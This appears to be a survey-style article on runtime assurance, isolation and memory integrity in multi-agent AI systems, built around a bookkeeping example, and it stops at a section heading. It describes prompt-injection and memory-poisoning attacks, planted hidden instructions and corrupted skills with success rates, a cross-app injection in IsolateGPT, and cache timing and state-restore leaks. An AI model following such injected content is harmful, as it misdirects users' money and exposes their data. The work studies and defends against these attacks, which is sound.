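# Runtime Assurance and Interruptibility in Multi-Agent AI Systems

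## Multi-agent systems and what can go wrong while they run

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share tasks, messages, tools or memory. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions towards a goal, such as sending an e-mail, editing a file or paying a bill, rather than only producing text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) adds that each agent makes its own decisions, may hold information that the others lack, and affects the others through messages or changes to their shared environment. Companies already use such systems for ordinary work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) mentions agents that schedule cloud operations, write and run code, manage financial workflows and direct other agents.

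AI agents need supervision after release as well as testing before it, because their behaviour depends on documents, messages and memories that did not exist during testing. Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and restricting it, or switching it to a safer mode, before it breaks a stated limit. Control engineers developed the idea for aircraft and factories, and researchers are now trying to apply it to AI agents. For a group of agents, much depends on whether the system keeps its users apart (isolation), whether its stored information stays trustworthy (memory integrity), and whether people can stop it (interruptibility).

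### One request, from context to payment

Suppose a firm uses three agents to run a bookkeeping service for small businesses. An orchestrator assigns work to the other two and collects their results. A research agent reads customers' mail and looks things up. A payments agent can move money out of customers' bank accounts. All three share one memory store. The customers include a bakery and a florist.

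The bakery's owner asks the service to pay this month's flour bill. The service opens a session, which is one bounded run of the agents for this customer and this task, with its own context, credentials and temporary files. The context is the text a model reads before producing its next output. It contains the firm's standing instructions, the owner's request, and any documents, messages and memories that have come in since. The harness is the software around the model that supplies this context, runs the model's tool calls and stores its state.

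The orchestrator assigns the research agent to find the bill. The research agent's model outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "search the bakery's inbox for invoices from the mill", and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. The invoice is for 840 euros, payable to an account ending in 31. The research agent sends these details to the orchestrator in a message, which is text from one agent that enters another agent's context, and the orchestrator forwards them to the payments agent. The research agent also makes a memory write, saving "the mill's account ends in 31" to persistent memory, which stores information an agent can retrieve in later sessions, so that nobody has to search for the number next month. Then the payments agent's model outputs a tool call to the bank, the harness executes it, and 840 euros leave the bakery's account. The transfer is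 a side effect, a change that an agent makes outside itself.

A wrong message can be corrected, but money sent in a wrong transfer may never be recovered. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, call the point where a decision turns into an action the agent-execution boundary. They want planning and action to stay far enough apart that someone can still check, delay or block the decision there. A component that does this is called a gate, and an action can take effect only after the gate admits it. A gate gives little protection if actions can bypass it. If the research agent holds a copy of the bank credentials, it can transfer money without going through the gate. The service then lacks complete mediation, which requires every route to a side effect to pass through the gate.

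Suppose the invoice is forged. It may contain a sentence that the research agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which is prompt injection. Or it may give a false account number, which the research agent saves. This is memory poisoning, in which someone causes false or harmful content to enter persistent memory, where it affects later behaviour. Without a record of the false number's provenance, meaning where the information came from and what the agent derived it from, the entry looks like any other. Such a record would show that the number came from an e-mail attachment and that the owner never confirmed it.

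### Isolation, memory integrity and interruptibility

Session isolation prevents data, authority or instructions in one session from reaching another without permission. Memory integrity means that only authorised sources can write to persistent memory, and that each entry influences only decisions over which its source has authority. Interruptibility means that an authorised person can pause or halt the system, and that its side effects then stop. The bookkeeping service can have any one of these properties without the others.

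A service isolates its customers by giving each one a separate store, separate credentials and a separate context. The forged invoice still works because nothing crosses from one customer to another. The invoice arrives in the bakery's own inbox, the research agent writes the false number into the bakery's own store, and next month's flour money goes to the forger.

In the reverse design, each owner confirms supplier details by telephone before they enter the memory store, so every entry is true and comes from someone entitled to supply it, but all customers share the store. When the florist asks what a fair price for deliveries would be, the research agent retrieves the bakery's delivery contract, and a confidential figure from it appears in the florist's answer. Although the memory is sound, the figure leaks because nothing isolates one customer's data from another's.

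A service with both may still be hard to stop. If someone at the firm notices a problem and halts the orchestrator, the payments agent may keep sending the forty transfers already in its queue, because a stop command to one program does not necessarily reach the work it has passed to others. Even a perfect stop button would not prevent payments on forged invoices, because those payments look normal and nobody has a reason to press the button.

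The properties do lean on one another in one place. After a halt the firm wants the service in a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. If the false account number is still in memory, the restart brings the fault back. (Safe interruptibility, despite the name, is a separate matter. It means that interruptions during training do not change what a learning agent learns to do.)

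### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

The firm wants to use the payments agent even though nobody can prove in advance that it will always act correctly. Control engineers have faced this problem for decades. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. The patient is a part of the system that engineers cannot verify, but the pump must still be safe.

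The best-known answer is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted factories and defence systems to be able to replace their control software without shutting down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. That fails for upgrades, because the old copies outvote any change made to only a minority, even a good one, and a bug in a new version installed on the majority makes the whole system fail. Simplex instead keeps a simple, trusted controller beside the complex new one, and leaves the new one in charge only while the simple one could still take over safely.

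Part of the 1995 design resembles the gate in front of the bank. The new application software may communicate only within its own module and with a "safety unit", which handles all traffic to the rest of the system. This is very nearly complete mediation. Sha and colleagues call the restriction a necessary condition, because without it the safety unit could not hold the new software in a safe state. For a demonstration, they invited audiences to insert arbitrary bugs into a program that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and reported that control could improve but not degrade. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Sha, describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a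 system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong, which makes its job harder than it sounds. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it satisfies the safety rule, but no brakes can save it. They therefore separate the constraint set, the states that satisfy the rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which the system can go on satisfying it for all time. Take a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* towards it, whose brakes take off at most one metre per second every second. The safe set is then

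$$v^2 \le 2d$$

At 8 metres from the wall, a car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 4 metres per second or less. At 5 metres per second it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

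Here *x* is the present state, *u*<sub>des</sub> the untrusted controller's command, φ the predicted state one step later, *C*<sub>S</sub> the safe set, and *u*<sub>b</sub> the backup controller's command. If the predicted state is still recoverable, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over. The monitor doesn't need to determine whether the command is good, which is often impossible. Sha would reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest.

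In May 2016, a runtime assurance system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot. The system's requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and pilots can interrupt a rescue or turn the system off. One pilot indicated that a single false rescue would probably lead pilots to turn it off. I suspect bookkeepers would react the same way to a gate that holds up legitimate invoices.

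Sha writes that before engineers rely on such a design, they must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller will run in time and work correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible. For the bookkeeping service, this means that no agent can edit the gate's rules, the gate decides before the bank receives the order, and the fallback works even when all three agents misbehave.

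The fallback might be to hold the transfer and ask the owner. The analogy with the car is weaker here, because a monitor can predict a car's next state from equations of motion, but nobody has equations for what follows from a payment to an unfamiliar account. Holding everything is not always safe either. If the payments agent has emptied one account to cover wages from another and then stops halfway, the staff go unpaid. Some designs, including SagaLLM according to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), pair actions with others that compensate for them. But no action compensates for money that a thief has already withdrawn, so for payments the last recoverable state is before the transfer.

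Researchers who borrow from Simplex mostly acknowledge this. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the adaptation as an open question, because agents fail through probabilistic reasoning errors and protocol breaches, whereas older systems failed through hardware faults and explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging whether a language model's industrial advice is admissible, separates the model from an independent evaluator but disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified system. A draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), questions the design's main attraction, which is that the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) should attach to the gate, so that a firm can replace the model without repeating the argument. According to the draft, nobody had stated precisely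 when this holds, and a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions. Until that is settled, a firm that replaces the model behind its payments agent would do well to re-examine the gate.

### Why tests of single agents do not establish the safety of the group

A firm needs both testing before deployment, which covers situations that testers have chosen, and runtime assurance, which deals with the situations that actually arise. A gate enforces only the limits that someone wrote down, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller behind it. Tests, meanwhile, cannot cover every situation. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time, so trial results alone cannot give systematic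 assurance. It cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents reached a safety score of 60%, with 68.4% for content safety and only 30.4% for behavioural safety. Such scores become outdated quickly as models change, but the gap between them is more useful because it suggests that checks on what a model writes are a poor guide to what an agent does.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole vehicle or drone system behaves correctly, because information can change or disappear at each boundary between components. They therefore divide assurance among three methods. Testing finds failures and calibrates the monitor's thresholds, formal verification proves properties of the parts that are small enough, and a Simplex layer enforces the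 limits while the system runs.

The forged invoice shows the difficulty even though every component behaves normally. When tested alone, the research agent correctly reports the account number on an invoice, the memory store returns exactly what was put in, and the payments agent pays the right sum to the account on file. Each passes its test, but together they send the bakery's money to a forger. The fault lies in how they are combined, because the system depends on somebody having checked the account numbers on file.

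Phan, Yang and colleagues use a form of proof that makes such assumptions explicit in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. If one component guarantees *q* provided that *p* holds, and another guarantees *p* unconditionally, the two together guarantee *q*. In the bookkeeping service, *q* is "money goes only to genuine suppliers" and *p* is "the account numbers on file are genuine". The payments agent passed its test with a clean store, which supports *q* given *p*, but no test supported *p* itself.

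Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They trace this to unequal information, network effects and shared state, among other causes. They also claim that agents may coordinate in ways that even an observer who sees every message cannot distinguish from harmless traffic. This stronger claim deserves more caution, because they are deliberately anticipating threats that few people have yet observed in practice. But individually safe agents can form an unsafe system without secret collusion, as the invoice example shows.

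Human approval does not automatically close the gap. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows one agent's general intention while a second agent calls a payment interface and a third modifies a financial database. The bakery's owner would see only "pay flour bill" and a single button. The researchers also scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, using a three-point scale on which they expected an average of at least 2. The average was 1.231 for threats from non-determinism, where the same input can produce different behaviour. A generative model drafted the list of threats and a certified practitioner reviewed it, so the exact score is not very reliable, but low coverage is what one would expect from older frameworks, which mostly assume predictable software.

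Giving every agent its own monitor is not enough either, because one agent's fallback may depend on another's. Phan and colleagues demonstrate this with a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the planning component's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station. The battery threshold is right only if the way back uses no more energy than the way out, and only the fallback version of the navigation component guarantees that. So when planning falls back, navigation must fall back too. Without such agreements between components, a central monitor would have to analyse every combination of normal and fallback modes. There are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations for *n* components, which means eight for three agents and more than a million for twenty. The bookkeeping service needs the same coordination. If the payments agent's gate holds a transfer and the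 orchestrator is not notified, the orchestrator may treat the missing confirmation as a failure and order the payment again.

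## Keeping sessions and users apart

The bookkeeping service runs the bakery's and the florist's sessions on the same software, so their data can mix in any component the sessions share. This can happen in the context the model reads, the index agents use to search stored information, the files they write, the credentials they hold, their connections to tools, and the cache of the server that runs the model. Separating the data at one of these layers doesn't separate it at the others. The service could give each customer a separate context and still expose the bakery's prices through a log file.

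### Separate contexts and the IsolateGPT design

Any text in a model's context can influence what it produces next. If the florist's contract and the bakery's question are in the same context, an instruction to ignore the contract is only more text, which the model may not follow. The dependable remedy is to keep the contract out of that context. The firm can run each session as a separate process (a running program whose memory other programs cannot normally read) or inside a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The virtual machine protects better, because processes share one operating system and a flaw in it can expose them all. Neither method helps if the harness itself fetches the florist's contract and puts it in the bakery's context.

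*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built around process isolation. The design separates apps rather than users because its concern is apps from outside developers. Assistants usually hold the descriptions and data of all installed apps in one shared context. Wu and colleagues built such a system for comparison and gave it two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app's description contained an instruction to add ten dollars to the other app's fares, and the model followed it.

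IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process, called a spoke, with its own instance of the model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and carries all traffic between spokes. For example, if the user asks the assistant to e-mail a colleague a report from a cloud drive, the report passes through the hub on its way from the drive app's spoke to the e-mail app's spoke.

1. A planning model in the hub works out that the e-mail app should handle the request and will probably need the drive app.
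2. The hub starts the e-mail spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The model in the e-mail spoke finds that it lacks the file. It cannot contact the drive app, and has no information about whether the user has one. It can only ask the hub for a function, such as fetching a file.
4. The hub returns the format that such a request must follow, compares the request with its own plan, and asks the user to approve it. If the plan did not foresee the request, the dialog carries a warning.
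5. The drive spoke fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's approval. The user must also approve the e-mail before it goes out.

The programs that pass these messages along contain no language model, so instructions hidden in a message cannot change where it goes. They drop any message that does not follow the format, and they can check a date or a number automatically. Free text is harder to check because nobody has a foolproof detector for malicious instructions, so the design leaves that judgement to the user.

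Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to take over another or steal data. In the system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, and the model's own safeguards stopped most of the rest. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission dialog, and every dialog carried a warning. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 7.6% counts attacks that a careless user could have allowed, not attacks that caused harm. The experiment did not measure how often people click through the warnings. It also used only attacks, so it did not measure how often harmless requests trigger false warnings.

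The design does not protect an app from malicious content inside its own process. A malicious e-mail can take over the e-mail app and misuse whatever the app holds, though it should not reach the cloud drive without the user's consent. The bakery's forged invoice is an attack of this kind.

### Entries that are right for one user and wrong for another

A retrieval index lets an agent search stored text by similarity of meaning. If customers share an index, a search returns the best match regardless of who owns it, which is how the bakery's delivery contract could reach the florist. The firm can build a separate index for each customer, or keep one index and have the harness check each entry's owner before the entry reaches the model. Separate indexes are safer because they don't rely on a programmer remembering to include that check.

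But some users want to share. The bakery's owner and her shift manager both benefit if the service remembers how the bakery files its invoices. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines contamination that comes from ordinary sharing of this kind, while most earlier work studied deliberate memory poisoning. One user tells the agent something that is correct for her own task, and the agent stores it and later applies it to another user's task, where it is wrong.

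The protocol compares two runs of the same task. Let *S* be the shared store before the first user's session and *S*⁺ the store afterwards. A second user then makes a request *x*. If *R* is what the agent retrieves from the store for that request and *f* is the agent, the two answers are, in shortened notation,

$$y^- = f(x, R(S)), \qquad y^+ = f(x, R(S^+))$$

Contamination is a harmful change from *y*⁻ to *y*⁺ caused by the added entry. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 harmless conventions by hand, paired each with up to three related tasks, and ran every pair three times. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly from the clean store.

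They divide the effects into three types:

- **Semantic contamination** changes what the agent takes a request to mean. A user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong count.
- **Transformation contamination** changes how the agent processes data. One user wants costs rounded to whole numbers, and the agent then rounds the costs of someone who needs the exact figures.
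- **Procedural contamination** changes the steps the agent follows. In one test a user agreed that the agent should skip messages containing web links when counting activity. The agent later skipped them for a user who had asked for a ranking by all messages.

Yang and colleagues tested two agents. One writes database code to answer questions about two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and the other assists users of a simulated Slack workspace. With the raw shared store, contamination affected 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. They then added a cleaning step. Before each interaction enters the store, a language model rewrites it to remove personal preferences and local conventions. If the model cannot separate these from the useful content, it stores nothing. The table gives the percentage of contaminated runs without and then with this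 step.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning nearly solves the problem on Slack because the store contains only conversation. Once the sentence stating a convention is gone, the agent has nothing left to apply. The hospital agent also stores the code that answered each earlier question and uses it as a template for new questions. Cleaning removes the sentence "round costs to whole numbers" but leaves the rounding command in the code, and the agent copies it.

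Leftover code does more harm when the agent relies on it more heavily. MIMIC-III has seventeen tables, and more than half of the queries combine at least three, so writing fresh code is difficult and the agent copies more. A better cleaner might find a rounding command because it sits in one place, but a procedural convention can shape the order of the steps and the whole structure of the program, so there may be no single line to delete. That would explain why cleaning barely changed the procedural rate on MIMIC-III.

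These failures are hard to notice. In the raw eICU runs, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers and 2% produced no answer. On MIMIC-III, the contaminated code broke more often, and 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user.

The percentages do not measure how often contamination happens in real offices. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and picked later tasks that resembled them. The Slack results come from nine conventions, and every test used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. A few answers might have changed anyway because models vary from run to run, but that cannot explain much of the Slack result, since the rate fell to 6% once the conventions were gone. A newer model might ask what the user means by "last year", but it would still face the same difficulty with stored code, which includes no description of the conditions under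 which it was correct.

### Colleagues with different rights

A shared system can give people wrong answers through contamination, and it can also give them correct information that they should not have. The bakery's owner may want her shift manager to see the delivery schedule but not the wages. Partitioning by customer would keep both in the same data store, because they belong to the same customer.

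*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures such leaks with a benchmark of 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each fact in a scenario is labelled with whether it is appropriate for the task and which people may see it. For example, the personnel department may be allowed to see a medical appointment, but mentioning it in a reply about someone's availability for a meeting would still be inappropriate. The scenarios contain no attackers, and each task can be completed without revealing anything improper.

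Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three arrangements: one agent that sees everything, one agent per user with a central coordinator, and one agent per user with messages passing directly between agents. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, even though the agents were instructed to put privacy first. A run also counted as a failure if the agents missed a fact that the task required, so a failed run did not necessarily leak private information. The single agent fails in every run by definition, since all users talk to an agent that holds everyone's data. With one agent per user, between 10% and 34% of the facts that a colleague should not have seen reached that colleague's agent, depending on the model and the arrangement.

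Even these rates need careful interpretation, because a fact counted as leaked if it leaked in any of a scenario's three runs. Human annotators agreed with the labels on who may see what in 80.6% of cases, so reasonable people disagree about some of the "violations".

Adding memory improved the agents' work but caused them to leak more restricted information. In the direct-message arrangement, Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private memory store and access to a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, and fewer inappropriate facts appeared in messages between agents. Yet the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong users rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. A firm that monitored only the messages would have missed this increase, because the agents had written the facts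 into the shared store, where any user's agent could read them.

The models rarely revealed personal facts that were irrelevant to the task. In the single-agent system, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed only 0.2% of them, but it revealed 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason behind "unavailable from 10 to 11", and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Rates fell substantially when the researchers supplied a version without the private detail and marked what was sensitive. They point out that this requires somebody to know already which details are appropriate, which is the judgement the model should be making. The rule for wages is simple, so the bakery would do better to keep them in a store that the shift manager's agent cannot open.

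### Files, credentials and reused connections

Agents write temporary files, and the software around them writes logs. Giving each session its own virtual disk and deleting it when the session ends removes the temporary files. Logs are often stored elsewhere so that engineers can read them after a failure. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (*The Illusion of Local Privacy*, 2026) submitted prompts containing unique random markers to two desktop programs that run language models, LM Studio and Ollama, then searched the files that the programs manage. With the default settings they tested, LM Studio had copied prompts into a plain-text log, where the markers were still readable days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the program stopped the copying. They found no prompts in Ollama's files.

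Credentials determine how much damage a mix-up can do. If the payments agent holds one bank login that covers every customer, a transfer meant for the bakery's supplier can leave the florist's account, and the bank has no reason to refuse it. The firm can instead give each bakery session its own credential, which works only for the bakery's account and expires when the session closes. The bank would then reject the misdirected transfer even if every layer above it had failed. It would not stop the forged invoice, because that takes money from the bakery's own account.

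An agent's connection to a tool or database may outlive the session that used it. Opening a connection takes time, so servers keep a pool of open ones and reuse them for one request after another. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes how this reuse broke isolation between users in 2023. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and an open-source library managed the pool of connections to it. Each request went out and its answer came back through the same connection, which then returned to the pool.

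If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive data meant for someone else. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as a valid reply. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

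Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment-related information, including names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. It believed that extremely few people's data actually reached someone else. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. This check catches mix-ups from any cause, including undiscovered bugs.

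This failure did not involve a language model, so training could not have prevented it. It matters for agents because halting an agent cancels its requests. If the bookkeeping firm stops forty sessions at once, it may leave forty unread answers in its connections. The simplest precaution is to close a connection after a cancelled request instead of returning it to the pool.

### The model server

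Language models are large, so one running copy often serves many customers. As the model processes a text, the server stores intermediate results for each piece in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Some servers can also save a conversation's cache and reload it later.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the saving feature in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models. They set up two customers, each with a valid key to the server. The first held a conversation containing a random secret and saved its state. The second then requested that state, and the server restored it in all 200 trials, 50 for each of four models. The server checked that the second customer was entitled to use the service (authentication) but not that the saved conversation belonged to that customer (authorisation).

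The second customer then asked the model to continue the restored conversation, and the secret appeared in 126 of 200 outputs. Gemma and Qwen each reproduced it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in one. The server had already handed over the first customer's state in every trial, so Phi-4's low count in this test does not show that it protects customers.

The attack requires a valid key and an operator who has switched on the saving feature. Ibrahim and colleagues ran both customers on their own server and tested no commercial service, so the result shows a flaw in only one version of one program.

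A cache can also leak information through response times, without releasing any text. If two prompts begin with the same words, the server can reuse its earlier work on that opening and answer sooner. With Gemma, the first word of the answer arrived after 318 milliseconds on average when the opening was in the cache, and after 2,998 milliseconds when it was not. A customer can therefore guess how someone else's prompt begins, submit the guess, and time the reply. In the experiments, the two sets of times never overlapped for any model, even over a real long-distance connection. Simulated network delays blurred the difference only when they became very irregular. The guess has to match from the first word, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for reading an unknown document. A separate cache for each customer prevents this leak, but the server must then process common material,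 such as the firm's standing instructions, once for every customer.

Clearing memory after each request is difficult because every copy of a customer's text has to be found. After twelve customers had used the same server process one after another, Ibrahim and colleagues found 110 copies of text from eleven of them still in the computer's memory. The server had copied each prompt several times while preparing it for the model, and releasing memory does not erase its contents. A modified version that overwrote the cache and some other structures reduced the copies to 78, but these still included text from eleven customers. Overwriting the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so speed is no reason to skip it.

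Reading this leftover text requires a program running on the same computer under the same user account, which an ordinary customer of the bookkeeping service would not have. In a separate test with one model, the researchers found no markers in the process's memory regions after shutting the server down, although this does not prove that the physical memory was blank. Running a separate process for each customer and shutting it down after use would therefore help where selective cleaning did not, but it would mean loading a model of several gigabytes each time.

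### What resets hide, and what isolation costs

Benchmarks commonly restore a clean state between tasks so that one result cannot affect the next. This makes scores comparable, but it also removes the conditions under which sessions mix. In the notation above, a benchmark that resets the store measures only *y*⁻. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent could complete from the clean store. Such a benchmark would therefore have shown no problem with these tasks, although they failed in 57 to 71% of runs once the store contained another user's entry.

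The same limit applies to the tests of defences. Wu and colleagues refreshed the system after every attack, so their results cannot show whether an attack leaves something in an app's memory that causes harm a week later. Gupta and colleagues kept memory for only one run. They could see a secret spread among co-workers during a task, but they acknowledge that they could not see information from one task appearing in a later one. A test for the bookkeeping service would have to run many customers' sessions in succession on the same live system, with a unique marker in each customer's data. Testers would then search later outputs, files and stores for the markers, and repeat some tasks from a clean copy to catch wrong answers that contain no marker.

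A service that wiped everything after each session would have much less data to leak, but it would have to look up the mill's account number every month. Wu and colleagues give a small example of this drawback. A user told a medical app her name, e-mail address and recent heart surgery, and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The system without isolation passed information about the surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the user refused, the travel app received neither that information nor her name, so she had to enter her details again. They consider the extra effort necessary. A permission dialog that listed each item separately could have reduced it.

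Isolation also takes time and money. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the test requests, but requests that used several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. Those times exclude the time a user would spend reading and approving permission requests, because the researchers approved them all automatically. On a sample of the requests, the cost was 1.85 times as high. The tests used an early version of GPT-4, so the response times are out of date, but planning with several models will still cost more than planning with one.

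Giving each user a separate agent may also make the agents' work worse. In PiSAs, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97% of the necessary facts when one agent could see everything, but 54% when each user had a separate agent and the agents had to ask one another for information. Correct decisions fell from 74% to 59%. One filter that checked what the single agent had gathered cut inappropriate disclosures from 25% to 6%, but reduced the share of necessary facts to 78%.

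For the bookkeeping firm, the drawbacks of separation depend on whose data is being separated. The bakery never needs the florist's data, so keeping the two strictly apart mainly means more computing time and some repeated work. The bakery's owner and her shift manager do need some of each other's information, so every restriction between them risks withholding something one of them needs to do the job.

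## How persistent memory is corrupted, and the limits of screening its content

Keeping customers apart does not stop the forged invoice. Its false account number passes through four stages before the bakery loses money: an agent writes it to memory, the store keeps it, a later session retrieves it, and an agent acts on it. The last stage may come weeks after the first, and the session that sends the money may contain no trace of the invoice.

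### From the invoice to the payment

An agent may save something without anyone telling it to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write a memory entry. A document may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The firm's standing instructions may ask the agent to save whatever looks useful, which leaves the choice to the model. When the context fills up or a session ends, the model may condense the conversation into notes. After finishing an unfamiliar job, an agent may save the steps as a procedure. A supplier's account number looks useful, so the research agent would probably save it even if the invoice contained no instruction to do so.

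Memory stores keep entries in forms such as whole passages, separate facts or summaries. Some harnesses search for entries that resemble the current request, while others load an entire memory file into the context at the start of every session. Both methods present entries to the model as part of the agent's existing knowledge.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026) measured these stages in a simulated office assistant. They combined five memory systems with four models and filled each memory with a fictional work week. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, delivering the false content by e-mail or calendar invitation. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the malicious entries, and about 60% activated when a user later made a harmless request. Only the two memory systems that transform content before saving it stored fewer than 100%.

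Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, also score storage and later use separately:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{planted})$$

In Xu and colleagues' 36 test cases involving memory, the share of entries planted ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5.4 to 66.7% for Qwen3-235B. Depending on the model, between 44% and 100% of the planted entries took effect in at least one of five later sessions. The rate didn't fall steadily from the first session to the fifth, because the memory file stayed the same. Every later session began with a request on the same topic as the planted entry, so they treat these figures as an upper bound on what ordinary use would produce.

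The two studies report very different rates of malicious content getting into memory. A likely reason is that the memory systems in the office test save most of what arrives, while in the tests by Xu and colleagues the model had to decide to edit its memory file, and some models usually declined. A harness that saves everything automatically gives the model no chance to decline.

### False facts, hidden instructions and corrupted skills

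The harmful entry may be a false fact, such as a wrong account number. It may be a hidden instruction for the agent to do something extra later, such as sending a copy of the monthly accounts to an outsider. Or it may be a corrupted skill, a saved procedure with a harmful step added or a necessary one removed, such as a procedure for paying suppliers that leaves out the call to the owner.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared false information with hidden instructions in 1,896 simulated cases on seven models. They placed each in the earlier conversation, in memory or in a reusable skill, then followed it with a harmless request. For comparison, they tried each attack within the request that first brought in the malicious content. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

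| Content | Same request | Earlier conversation | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| False information | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

A model that resists an attack when it first arrives may still carry it out later. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of hidden instructions in the request where they arrived, but 92.6% once they were part of a skill.

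False information succeeds more often, probably because the agent doesn't have to do anything the user didn't ask for. In one case a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but took the product number from a corrupted record, so it deleted the wrong item. The forged invoice works the same way. The owner asked for a payment, so a check that only compares the action with her request would find nothing wrong.

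Corrupted skills can also become more entrenched with use. Dash and colleagues point out that some agents revise their own skills and treat any step that ran without an error as validated. Later revisions build on the harmful step, and other steps may come to depend on it. Li and colleagues found that skills keep their influence longer than conversation does. As they increased the number of requests between planting false information and triggering it, up to 20, its success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when it was planted in conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was planted in skills.

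An attack that fails once may still succeed later. Li and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had stored a hidden instruction in memory and retried the failed ones in a fresh session, without adding new malicious content. The cumulative success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. A language model simulated the tools in most of these tests, but the attacks also worked in OpenCode, a real agent framework with working files and databases. About 40% of 150 cases succeeded there on each of two models.

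### MemPoison and the retest of MINJA

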